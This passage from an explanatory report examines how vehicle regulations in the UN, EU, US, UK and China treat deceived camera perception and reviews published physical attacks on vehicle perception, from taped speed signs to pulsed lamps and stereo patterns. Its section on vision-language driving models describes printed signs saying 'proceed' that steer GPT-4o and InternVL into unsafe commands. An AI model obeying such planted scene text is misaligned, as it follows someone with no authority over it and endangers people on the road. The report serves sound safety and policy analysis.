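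These duties are the same for a car with a supervising driver and for a driverless one. Any difference has to come from the manufacturer's own assessment of how much harm a false reading of an 80 speed limit could do.

### Driver assistance and motorway automation

Level 2 systems are also subject to UN Regulation No. 171, which requires them to try to determine the speed limit. UNECE distinguishes requirements that a system must always meet from those that it "shall aim to" meet, where circumstances or outside disturbances may still change the output. The speed-limit requirement is of the second kind, so one misread sign does not prove that the system violates the regulation.

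The manufacturer also sets system boundaries, the limits within which the system is designed to help. For instance, it can exclude heavy snow and have the car switch the function off when it detects it. Excluding altered signs would achieve much less, because when the camera reads an altered sign as 80 with high confidence, the car cannot detect that the system is outside its boundaries and switch it off. The exclusion would mainly be a warning in the driver's manual that signs with tape on them may cause problems.

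Compliance rests on several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer describes the system's design, which helps the authority decide what to examine, and has to show that it assessed functional and operational safety thoroughly during development. The authority audits the documentation, and the system undergoes physical tests on a track and on public roads. UNECE presents this combination as compensating for uncertainty about situations that nobody tests directly. In most approvals, these situations probably include altered signs.

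A recital in an EU act published on EUR-Lex describes No. 171 as applying on a voluntary basis, "if fitted", so manufacturers don't have to build such an assistance system into a car. If a car has one, the regulation treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation for the system's limits. In the village street, the driver is therefore expected to notice the false 80.

UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping at level 3. It covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic, so it does not apply to the village street. The equivalent problem would be an altered speed limit sign at motorway roadworks. The system must follow traffic rules and must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Cyber-attacks must not impair its effectiveness, which the manufacturer demonstrates by complying with No. 155. Whether the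 altered sign counts as an attack therefore again depends on Annex 5 and the manufacturer's risk assessment.

The safety duty at level 3 differs from that at level 2 because the driver need not be watching, so the manufacturer of a lane-keeping system cannot count on the driver to notice the wrong reading. The system must handle the situation or hand over to the driver in time, and it can hand over only if it has some signal that the reading is doubtful.

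### EU rules for fully automated vehicles

A driverless shuttle comes under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route. The regulation also covers automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself within a parking facility. Level 3 lane keeping remains under UN Regulation No. 157, which the Commission intended to make compulsory through a separate EU list.

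The regulation comes closer to describing the problem than the UN cybersecurity rule does. Its legal definition of operational safety, which is close to SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a system fault. These hazards can result from functional insufficiencies (such as false or missed detection), operational disturbances (such as fog, sunlight or infrastructure), or reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users.

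Reading a 30 sign as 80 because of tape is a false detection in the ordinary sense, so the definition covers this hazard whether or not the tape was an attack. The definition's clause on misuse applies less clearly. A pedestrian who alters a sign may be a road user, but the clause presumably refers to people who behave badly in traffic, such as a cyclist who ignores a red light.

How much the manufacturer must do about the hazard depends on the meaning of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Human drivers can still read the taped 30, so the automated vehicle does worse than they do in the village street. But one altered sign may barely affect the overall risk over a year of driving, and a shuttle that brakes earlier than people do for pedestrians could be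 safer overall. A manufacturer could therefore pass the comparison even if anyone with a roll of tape can mislead the vehicle's camera.

The Commission considered these systems too complex to assess through driving tests alone. The manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime, and it must have a safety management system. The manufacturer's file describes the sensors and maps, the detection of objects and events, the acceptance criteria, and the design measures that keep the vehicle safe under faults and operational disturbances. It also explains how the manufacturer selected test scenarios. Approval authorities or their technical services assess the evidence.

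The altered sign is most likely to be left out when scenarios are selected. The regulation distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are reasonably foreseeable in normal operation, from critical ones. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability and difficult surroundings, such as low sun glaring into the camera. A taped sign fits best among the critical scenarios, but a manufacturer that ranks them by probability will struggle to rank a deliberate attack.

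In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules, mainly to add technical requirements for valet parking. Until then, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless vehicles had come to market under a small-series scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The new requirements are meant to let the Commission lift this limit for valet parking first.

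One requirement looks relevant to deceived perception. Where the parking function relies on information from outside the vehicle, the manufacturer must ensure that this information is available, compatible and secure. The provision probably concerns data from the garage's own sensors and computers, but it could also be read to cover a speed sign on the garage wall, in which case the manufacturer would have to consider who can reach the sign. The stakes are low in this case because the regulation caps valet parking at 30 km/h, whatever number the camera reads.

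Under the amendment, the authority sets the criteria for passing and failing tests, based on the regulation's requirements and scenarios. It may also call for additional scenarios within the conditions for which the function is designed, and could use this power to request a test with an altered sign. For shuttles on public streets, member states keep the right to regulate how the vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic, so European approval does not guarantee that a shuttle can run in a particular village.

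### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which will apply across a much wider area. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. No. 185 applies to cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, an online tracker of vehicle rules.

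WP.29 has adopted No. 185, but the regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026), which administers the 1958 agreement, notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted under the agreement unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it would enter into force when that period ends. A country may agree to the regulation but announce that it will not begin applying it on that date. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) points out that even where the regulation applies, it does not automatically permit driverless vehicles on public roads, and states still issue national approvals.

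The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own law, but it can decline if it explains why in writing. No. 26 therefore does not bind manufacturers until a country makes it national law.

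Both texts depend mainly on the manufacturer's own reasoning about safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

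Under the January draft, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable safety risk and performs at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would read the taped 30 correctly and slow down, so a manufacturer whose vehicle accelerates to 80 would have to explain why it still meets the standard. The manufacturer might answer that the vehicle outperforms people overall, and the wording does not clearly rule that out. But a comparison with a careful driver makes the failure harder to hide in an average than the EU's comparison of overall risk does.

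Cybersecurity will probably stay tied to No. 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that describes the cyber issues to be reported after sale as threats to a safety-relevant control unit, and aligns the reports with No. 155. A sign altered with tape doesn't threaten a control unit, so under that approach it would again have to enter the file as a safety hazard.

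The checks that authorities will make are not yet settled. A British paper for the working group's October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Its options for the group range from leaving the assessment section unchanged to removing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that guidance on interpreting the regulation was also still in draft in mid-2026. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and ask different questions about altered signs.

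Three other proposals in the same collection of papers from GlobalAutoRegs concern perception. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, which use a single model that may never produce a separate speed reading for an examiner to check. It says that there is limited insight into how such a model makes decisions and that the cause of an accident is difficult to find.

The United Kingdom and its approval agency are considering separate approval for automated driving systems, so that a supplier could have its system audited once and sell it for several vehicle types. They also recognize that requirements would be hard to split, companies might withhold information from one another, and legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if one company supplied the perception software and another supplied the planner that should check a speed-limit reading of 80, each might hold the other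 responsible.

The Netherlands proposes a management system for AI, with organisational processes for data, model development, validation and changes. It presents the absence of product-specific AI test procedures as an advantage. This approach could make manufacturers more systematic about altered signs, but an authority that checks processes learns only indirectly whether a particular car will misread a sign with four strips of tape on it.

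### The EU AI Act's exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, the latter of which the article mentions by name. A classifier that reads speed limits for a driverless car seems an obvious candidate for these requirements.

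Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not bind carmakers directly, though research papers sometimes cite it as if it did. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from Article 15, and from all but a handful of the Act's other provisions, when the AI is in a product regulated by certain older EU laws. These include the two main laws on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety.

The route to carmakers is indirect.

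1. Article 109 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to the EU's general vehicle safety law, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144.
2. When the Commission adopts detailed rules for automated vehicles under Article 11 of that law, and these concern AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 15 is one of them.
3. A manufacturer then has to follow whatever the Commission puts into the detailed rules.

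Article 107 does something similar for the main law on vehicle approval. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission may adapt the requirement to vehicles or decide that existing rules already serve the purpose. Carmakers will have no specific requirement on adversarial examples to meet under vehicle law until the Commission adds one.

Such a provision would fit naturally in the rules for fully automated vehicles, since the Commission based them on the same Article 11. The Commission does not appear to have added one so far. In the recitals of the March 2026 amendment, it cites progress in valet parking and the wish to align EU law with UNECE's work, but does not mention the AI Act. This may be because, under the Act's original timetable, the paragraph that Article 109 adds was to apply only from August 2026, five months after the amendment.

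### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no type approval is required. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if something turns out to be unsafe. The standards do not cover cybersecurity, so the agency does not check before a car goes on sale whether tape on a road sign can make the car's camera misread it.

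The US system is the least demanding, but it has produced the plainest official reference to the problem. NHTSA's 2022 best practices for vehicle cybersecurity recommend that manufacturers consider manipulation of sensor signals, such as altering road signs or provoking false positives in machine learning systems. Following these recommendations is voluntary.

The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It published a notice on 31 July 2026 and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management, testing methods and behaviour around road works, but none specifically on cybersecurity. The guidance could still cover altered signs under testing or system capabilities, and commenters can suggest that it does.

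In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel autonomously both safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Driving at 80 in a 30 zone is an infraction even if nobody gets hurt, so the test covers misread speed signs that a rule about collisions might miss. The principles used to apply the test must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Secretary of State authorises vehicles, and each one must have a company responsible for how it drives. The scheme depends on further regulations, which the government planned to have in place in the second half of 2027.

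China has chosen more detailed technical rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and, like UN Regulation No. 155, requires a cybersecurity management system. It adds specific requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. These help protect a vehicle's systems from intruders but do little to address road signs altered to mislead its cameras. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation for automated driving builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. Precise tests are easier to enforce than a manufacturer's own risk assessment, but they cover only the problems that regulators anticipated.

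### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Does it name deceived perception? | What must the manufacturer show? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155, in force | Manipulated sensor information, with a magnet at a gearbox as the example; no cameras or signs | Certified management system, exhaustive risk assessment, tested countermeasures | Approval authority or technical service, through documents and sample tests |
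| UN Regulation No. 171, in force; level 2 | Treats outside disturbances as a possible reason for varying output | Safe design within stated boundaries, with a driver in control | Approval authority, through an audit and physical tests |
| UN Regulation No. 157, in force; level 3 lane keeping | Refers to cyber-attacks and relies on No. 155 | No unreasonable risk and no foreseeable, preventable collisions | Approval authority or technical service |
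| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, in force, amended in March 2026 | False or missed detection, whatever the cause | No unreasonable risk compared with manual driving | Approval authority or technical service |
| UN Regulation No. 185, in force from the end of January 2027 at the earliest | Reaches it through the standard of a careful human driver | Safety management system and safety case | Approval authority; details of assessment under discussion |
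| Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted in June 2026 | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185, once a country incorporates it | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act, 2024 text | Yes, as adversarial examples | Nothing directly for type-approved vehicles; later vehicle rules must take Article 15 into account | Vehicle approval authorities, if such rules follow |
| United States | Yes, but only in voluntary guidance | Self-certification to standards that do not cover cybersecurity | Nobody before sale; NHTSA can act afterwards |
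| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024, awaiting further regulations | Reaches it through the duty to drive legally | Ability to drive safely and legally without supervision | The Secretary of State |
| China, GB 44495-2024, in force for new types | Concentrates on connections, communications, updates and data | Management system and compliance with specific technical requirements | Authorities, using the standard's test methods |

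## How feasible attacks on real vehicles are

Most of these rules leave it to the manufacturer to rate the risk of a deceived camera, and a cybersecurity rating depends on how feasible the attack is. Feasibility covers what attackers need to know about the car, what they need access to, how much time and what equipment they need, and how often the attack works. Published success rates are hard to compare because they may be percentages of photographs, video frames or complete drives past a sign. A car can still read a 30 speed limit sign correctly on every drive even if its classifier mislabels 90 per cent of the photographs of that sign.

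### Stickers, tape and projected pedestrians

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. This worked in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they shot from a moving car. However, they had trained the classifier themselves and used its internals to design the stickers, and its output did not control a car.

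In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used one strip of tape to make the cameras in Teslas built in 2016 misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They had no access to the camera's software. With adaptive cruise control on, a car began to accelerate towards the false limit, and the tester braked. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign. The test is still the closest precedent on a real car for a 30 sign being misread as 80, but the hardware is now ten years old.

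In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues projected images of pedestrians and signs onto roads and other surfaces. A Tesla slowed down for a projected pedestrian, and a commercial driver-assistance camera detected projected signs as real even when they appeared for only a fraction of a second. The attacker needed a projector and a suitable surface but no knowledge of the software, and left nothing behind.

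Researchers have since found many other physical ways to cause errors in camera perception. Fewer have examined whether these errors ever affect a vehicle's braking or acceleration.

### Why a wrong label may not move the car

A planner acts on objects that persist over time, so an error has to pass through several stages before it affects how the car drives. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones to find out where such errors stop propagating. For each attack, they drew a graph that links the first sensor error to a physical consequence and lists the conditions for each step.

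Some conditions recur across attacks. An attack counts as continuous in this scheme only if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of frames, although tracking can bridge the frames in which it fails. If the car has several sensors, the false reading has to dominate the fused result. To trigger emergency braking, an attack has to create a false object that is close to the car or whose predicted path will bring it close.

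The worked example is a lidar attack that creates a phantom vehicle ahead. Placing the phantom within five metres is difficult against modern sensors, so triggering hard braking directly is mostly theoretical. A phantom that moves at medium range is more practical, because the prediction software may predict that it will cut in, and the planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. A stage that filters out one attack can therefore amplify another. The graphs record expert judgement and do not measure how often an attack works. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. The graphs also leave out end-to-end designs.

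A group at the University of California, Irvine, had tested the same gap for stop signs in simulation. Its 2023 paper, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reported that established attacks for hiding a stop sign from a detector did not make the simulated car run the sign. The group then redesigned an attack to account for how the car moves and how large the sign appears along the way, and violation rates rose by around 70 per cent. So the later stages protect a car much better against attackers who ignore them than against those who take them into account. Ma, Wang and colleagues similarly point out in *ControlLoc* that researchers usually aim adversarial patches at object detection, although camera perception also includes tracking.

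### Four production cars and six published attacks

The best evidence on consumer cars comes from tests by Wang and colleagues, who discovered spatial memorization through them. They borrowed or rented four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Each could recognise stop signs, 25 mph signs or both.

Wang and colleagues tested only black-box attacks. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs and used each to compute stickers against two public detectors, which gave six attacks. In each test, they drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They repeated every test three times.

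Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked, a rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when they transferred the attacks between academic models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, each three times out of three. The attacks failed in all 54 drives past an altered 25 mph sign.

Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removing it, waiting for up to a minute and then driving past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. The team considers this memory a likely major reason for the low success rate and worked out its effect mathematically.

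Let f be the chance that the attack succeeds during one stretch of road just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let m be the number of such stretches on the approach. If f is the same throughout, then

chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

When f is 50 per cent and an approach has five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign in about 3 per cent of approaches but plants a false one in about 97 per cent. Averaging over frames would give 50 per cent for both.

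The same correction changes the results of older attacks, even when the attacker has access to the model's internals. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, Eykholt's stickers hid a stop sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average. They worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers detected signs would therefore usually pick up the stop sign as it came closer, and the estimated success rate per approach was 6.6 per cent. For one of the other methods, Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker without access to the internals would hide a real stop sign in 12.4 per cent of approaches and make the car detect a false one in 64.2 per cent.

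The formula treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably works at 18 metres too, so fᵐ may underestimate the chance of hiding a sign, and the formula may overestimate the chance of planting one.

The slow driving probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose that the car needs half a second to store a sign, and that a sticker has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each half-second of the last 30 metres. At 25 mph the approach lasts about five half-seconds, and the sign stays hidden throughout in 57 per cent of approaches. At 5 mph it lasts about 27, and the sign stays hidden in only 6 per cent. Three runs per combination is also a small sample, since an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs in about one case in twenty.

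These results don't directly measure the effect of the taped 30 sign, because the team tried to keep the 25 mph sign from being detected rather than change the number read from it. It is also unclear what a commercial car does after reading both 30 and 80 from the same sign.

The overall rate of 6.67 per cent roughly indicates how often a published attack will work on a random car, but it understates the risk for the manufacturer of the one car that two of the six attacks deceived in every run. An attacker can rent a car, as the researchers did, try several patterns and keep the one that works. That pattern will probably work on every car in a fleet of identical driverless taxis.

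### Recorded drives and a simulated crash

Openpilot is driver-assistance software that owners can add to many existing cars. Because its code is public, researchers often study it in place of the closed systems of large manufacturers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the neural network that openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead.

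Researchers altered the pixels of the leading car in every frame of recorded video. When that car was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack produced an average error of 34.45 metres. An error larger than the actual distance means that the network placed the car much too far away, which could lead the following car to brake late or not at all. At longer ranges the average error was about 8 metres. Random noise produced an average error of only 0.3 metres at close range.

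The attack that had caused the largest distance errors did little harm to a separate stop sign detector, which still found 89 per cent of the signs. With random noise, the detector found only 63 per cent, about the same as with a calculated attack, the fast gradient sign method. An attack's strength on one perception task is therefore weak evidence of its strength on another.

These numbers show which errors the network could make, but not whether an outsider could cause them. An attacker would need access to the video stream to change the pixels of a moving car frame by frame, and anyone with that access has already broken into the vehicle. The video was also a recording, so the errors could not change how the vehicle drove, and a change in its driving could not then correct them.

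A simulator can show how an attack on perception affects driving. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied software that combines several cameras, and in some versions lidar, into a map of the scene from above. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, they made a car invisible to the software, and the simulated vehicle crashed into it. They report that attacks designed for one model often worked on others and that adding lidar gave only limited protection.

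*What Would Trojans Do?*, a 2023 paper on multi-sensor vehicles, found, more reassuringly, that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect when other sensors contradicted it. The two findings are compatible, because Xie and colleagues also used an object designed to deceive camera and lidar together. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe another way to defeat sensor fusion, by forging lidar data that agree with what the camera sees. Deceiving both sensors takes more skill and equipment than putting tape on a sign.

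Attacks on the camera alone have a limited effect on obstacle detection. This does not hold for the 30 sign, because only the camera can read the speed limit, so a second sensor offers little help.

Attackers can also use the car's own movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that looks different as the viewing angle changes, so the perception software's estimate of an object's position gradually shifts. This false movement passes through tracking and prediction into planning, causing the car to abandon overtaking or brake hard unnecessarily. In Zhang's scheme, this is the more dangerous type of error because it lasts over many frames and changes in a way that prediction software will extrapolate.

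### Attacks with light

Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80 km/h. The attack didn't require touching the sign, and removing the mirror would remove the evidence. The experiment tested only sign classification, so in a car, memory of earlier signs, a map or a cautious planner could still have stopped the error.

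Other methods in the same survey depend on different lighting. One uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see but leave stripes in the picture, because many cameras read out an image row by row. Another uses patches that look harmless by day but reflect a car's headlights at night. Each method works only at certain hours or in certain places, which a feasibility rating can take into account.

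Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied a weakness in high-dynamic-range cameras. These cameras capture both a bright sky and a dark road by merging several exposures of different lengths, taken in quick succession. The merging relies on the light staying the same between exposures. A pulsed lamp brightens some exposures more than others, so the merged picture can come out too bright, too dark or with parts missing. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens, but no access to the camera or knowledge of the software that processes its images.

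The effect differed greatly between devices. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were extremely dark compared with frames under continuous light. A home security camera switched on its own night lighting in all ten trials, but never under a continuous lamp or one that flashed at random intervals. Several other cameras mainly produced brighter pictures.

The team ran openpilot on a comma 3X device in a parked car, with the lamp three metres in front of it. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23 of 100 frames. The area of a speed limit sign in the same scene never did, and mostly became brighter, with glare around it. Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither under the pulsed light. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular part of the software, and because the car was parked,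 the test could not show how it would have driven.

Distance and daylight both weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the change in brightness fell by about four fifths between two and eight metres. The change was large in darkness but small at 239 lux, roughly the light of a dim office. Wang and colleagues measured at least 25,000 lux in their tests on sunny afternoons. A car at 50 km/h covers three metres in about a fifth of a second, so a roadside lamp would have very little time to act at the distance used in the test. The attack seems more plausible at night against a car that is stationary or moving slowly.

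Part of the damage may also be unrelated to merging exposures. A comparison camera without this function produced severely dark frames in more than a quarter of cases. However, it produced far fewer extremely dark frames, which suggests that merging makes the problem worse in some devices.

An attacker who can touch the car has the simpler option of scratching the camera lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that scratches create streaks of light that shift the software's estimates of distance. The effect appeared with real cameras as well as in digital images, and a second, undamaged camera did not prevent it. An attacker has plenty of time to scratch the lens of a car parked on the street, but has to damage every car individually, and the driver or a mechanic may notice. Grit or careless cleaning could cause the same scratches, which would then be a maintenance problem.

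### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software takes a small patch in the left picture and looks for the same patch in the right one. The nearer the object, the larger the horizontal shift between the two pictures. If Z is the distance, F the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift, then

Z = F · B / s.

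A regular pattern matches equally well at several shifts between the left and right images of a stereo camera. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the two cameras are half a metre apart, and a striped panel stands seven metres away. The correct shift is about 71.4 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 61.4 and 81.4 pixels fit just as well, and the software may place the panel at 8.1 or 6.1 metres.

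According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university's announcement gives no success rates, and the team will present the full study in November 2026.

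Other work suggests that a simple pattern is not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plain repeated pattern, placed seven metres away, still produced a nearly correct estimate of 7.1 metres. The pattern needed a more carefully chosen structure to create enough ambiguity to matter. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered a whole vehicle with a computed texture, which made it blend into the background in the depth map. The physical test used 300 pairs of pictures from two phones and did not test whether a car would brake.

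Stripes also occur on fences and other ordinary objects, and Rampazzi points out that the error can arise without an attacker, which makes fixing it easier to justify. The error doesn't affect how a car reads the 30 sign, because the number on a sign doesn't depend on how far away it is. Cars without stereo cameras don't have this weakness.

### Signs that give orders

Researchers have begun to build driving software around large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models can reason about unusual scenes, but they may also treat text in the scene as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with printed signs carrying messages such as "proceed".

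One target of the sign attacks was DriveLM, a research system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera pictures and then for an action. With GPT-4o as the model, optimised signs produced the action the attacker wanted in 81.8 per cent of cases. On pictures not used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without an attack. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate on new pictures was 51.3 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent without an attack. The attack therefore raised the rate on new pictures by about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL.

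The team also put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle blocked by another, where the correct command was to stop. With GPT-4o, the command was to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases when the sign was on the blocking vehicle and in 92.5 per cent when it was to one side. With InternVL, the rates were 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. In one case, GPT-4o's output noted that moving could cause a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

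The attacker in this study doesn't need access to the model's internals, but must know the developer's instructions to the model and be able to test signs on it beforehand. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation. Not every sign with an order on it worked. In one street scene, the model did not follow either "go onward" or a first version of "proceed".

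DriveLM is not in production cars, and a robot in a corridor has little in common with a car in traffic. A real vehicle may also have a separate emergency brake that does not depend on the model's output. But the results matter for designs now in development, because every part of perception can work correctly, including the reading of the sign, and the vehicle can still follow instructions from someone who has no authority over it. A passer-by could notice the sign but might not understand it, since versions in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

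### What has happened on public roads

The best-known deliberate interference with driverless cars used traffic cones and required no calculation. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of driverless taxis put cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone.

The cone probably did not deceive the perception system, since there really was an object on the bonnet and the car responded cautiously. The attack was still more feasible than any in the research literature, because it required no knowledge of the software, cost almost nothing and worked on two companies' vehicles. It blocked a street, which is less serious than making a car drive past a school at 80 but can still be serious if an ambulance is behind the car. People hostile to driverless taxis have also smashed and burned them. So far they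 have preferred crude methods, much as Gilmer and colleagues expected.

No investigator appears to have traced a crash on a public road to an adversarial input. The well-known fatal crashes that involved perception failures had other causes. Gupta and Passerone cite the crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and an Uber test vehicle that hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Nobody had altered the scene to mislead either car.

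This absence of known attacks is evidence that they are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because an attack could go unnoticed. Tape can be removed, and a mirror or lamp leaves no trace. After a crash involving driver assistance, investigators may focus on why the driver failed to brake and not think to examine the sign. Even if they did, proving the cause would require the camera's images and the manufacturer's help in rerunning the software on them. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer and agreed with the companies not to name the models. This is normal practice in security research, but it means that an investigator would not know which models to suspect.

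Harmless misreadings would be even harder to find. A driver who sees 80 on the display in a 30 zone will probably blame the camera and drive on. The operator of a driverless taxi may have a record of the mismatch between the sign and the map, but has no obvious reason to publish it.

The evidence suggests that the taped 30 sign is a cheap attack that would fail against most current cars at the first attempt, but that a patient attacker could improve it by testing it on the car model they are targeting. The harm would depend mainly on what happens after the car misreads the sign, which few experiments have tested. The table lists the main studies from the most realistic setting to the least.

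| Setting | Study or event | What the attacker needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public roads | Cones in San Francisco, 2023 | A cone and access to a stationary car | Driverless taxis stopped until somebody removed the cone | Stops the car but does not misdirect it |
| Production cars | McAfee, 2020 | Tape on the sign | 35 mph read as 85, and a car began to accelerate | 2016 hardware; a newer camera resisted |
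| Production car and commercial camera | Nassi and colleagues, 2020 | A projector and a suitable surface | Car slowed for a projected pedestrian | Projection has to be visible to the camera |
| Production cars in a car park | Wang and colleagues | Stickers computed on public models | 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign | Poor transfer and sign memory; 5 mph, three runs each |
| Real vehicle at a test site | University of Florida | A pattern on the vehicle ahead | Distance error large enough to trigger braking; no rates | Affects stereo cameras only |
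| Parked car with openpilot | Domeke and colleagues | A pulsed lamp in line of sight | Cone area severely dark in 23% of frames, sign area in none | Three metres away; weak in brighter light |
| Small robot vehicle | Burbano and colleagues | A printed sign, the developer's instructions and trial access to the model | Wrong command in 42% to 93% of cases | No production car uses this system |
| Simulated driving | Xie and colleagues | Altered objects and knowledge of a similar model | Collision with a car the software did not see | Simulated sensors and traffic |
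| Real photographs and video, no vehicle response | Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Stickers and the classifier's internals | Wrong label in 84.8% of frames from a moving car | Researchers' own classifier |
| Phone pictures, no vehicle response | *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* | A texture over a whole vehicle | Vehicle blended into the background in the depth map | 300 picture pairs, no driving |
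| Recorded video, altered digitally | Chen and colleagues | The model's internals and access to the video stream | Average distance error of up to 34.45 m | Requires a break-in; the car cannot respond |
| Still pictures, altered digitally | Burbano and colleagues, on DriveLM | As for the robot vehicle | Attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o | Research system; no driving |

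## Rating the risk with hazard analysis and threat analysis

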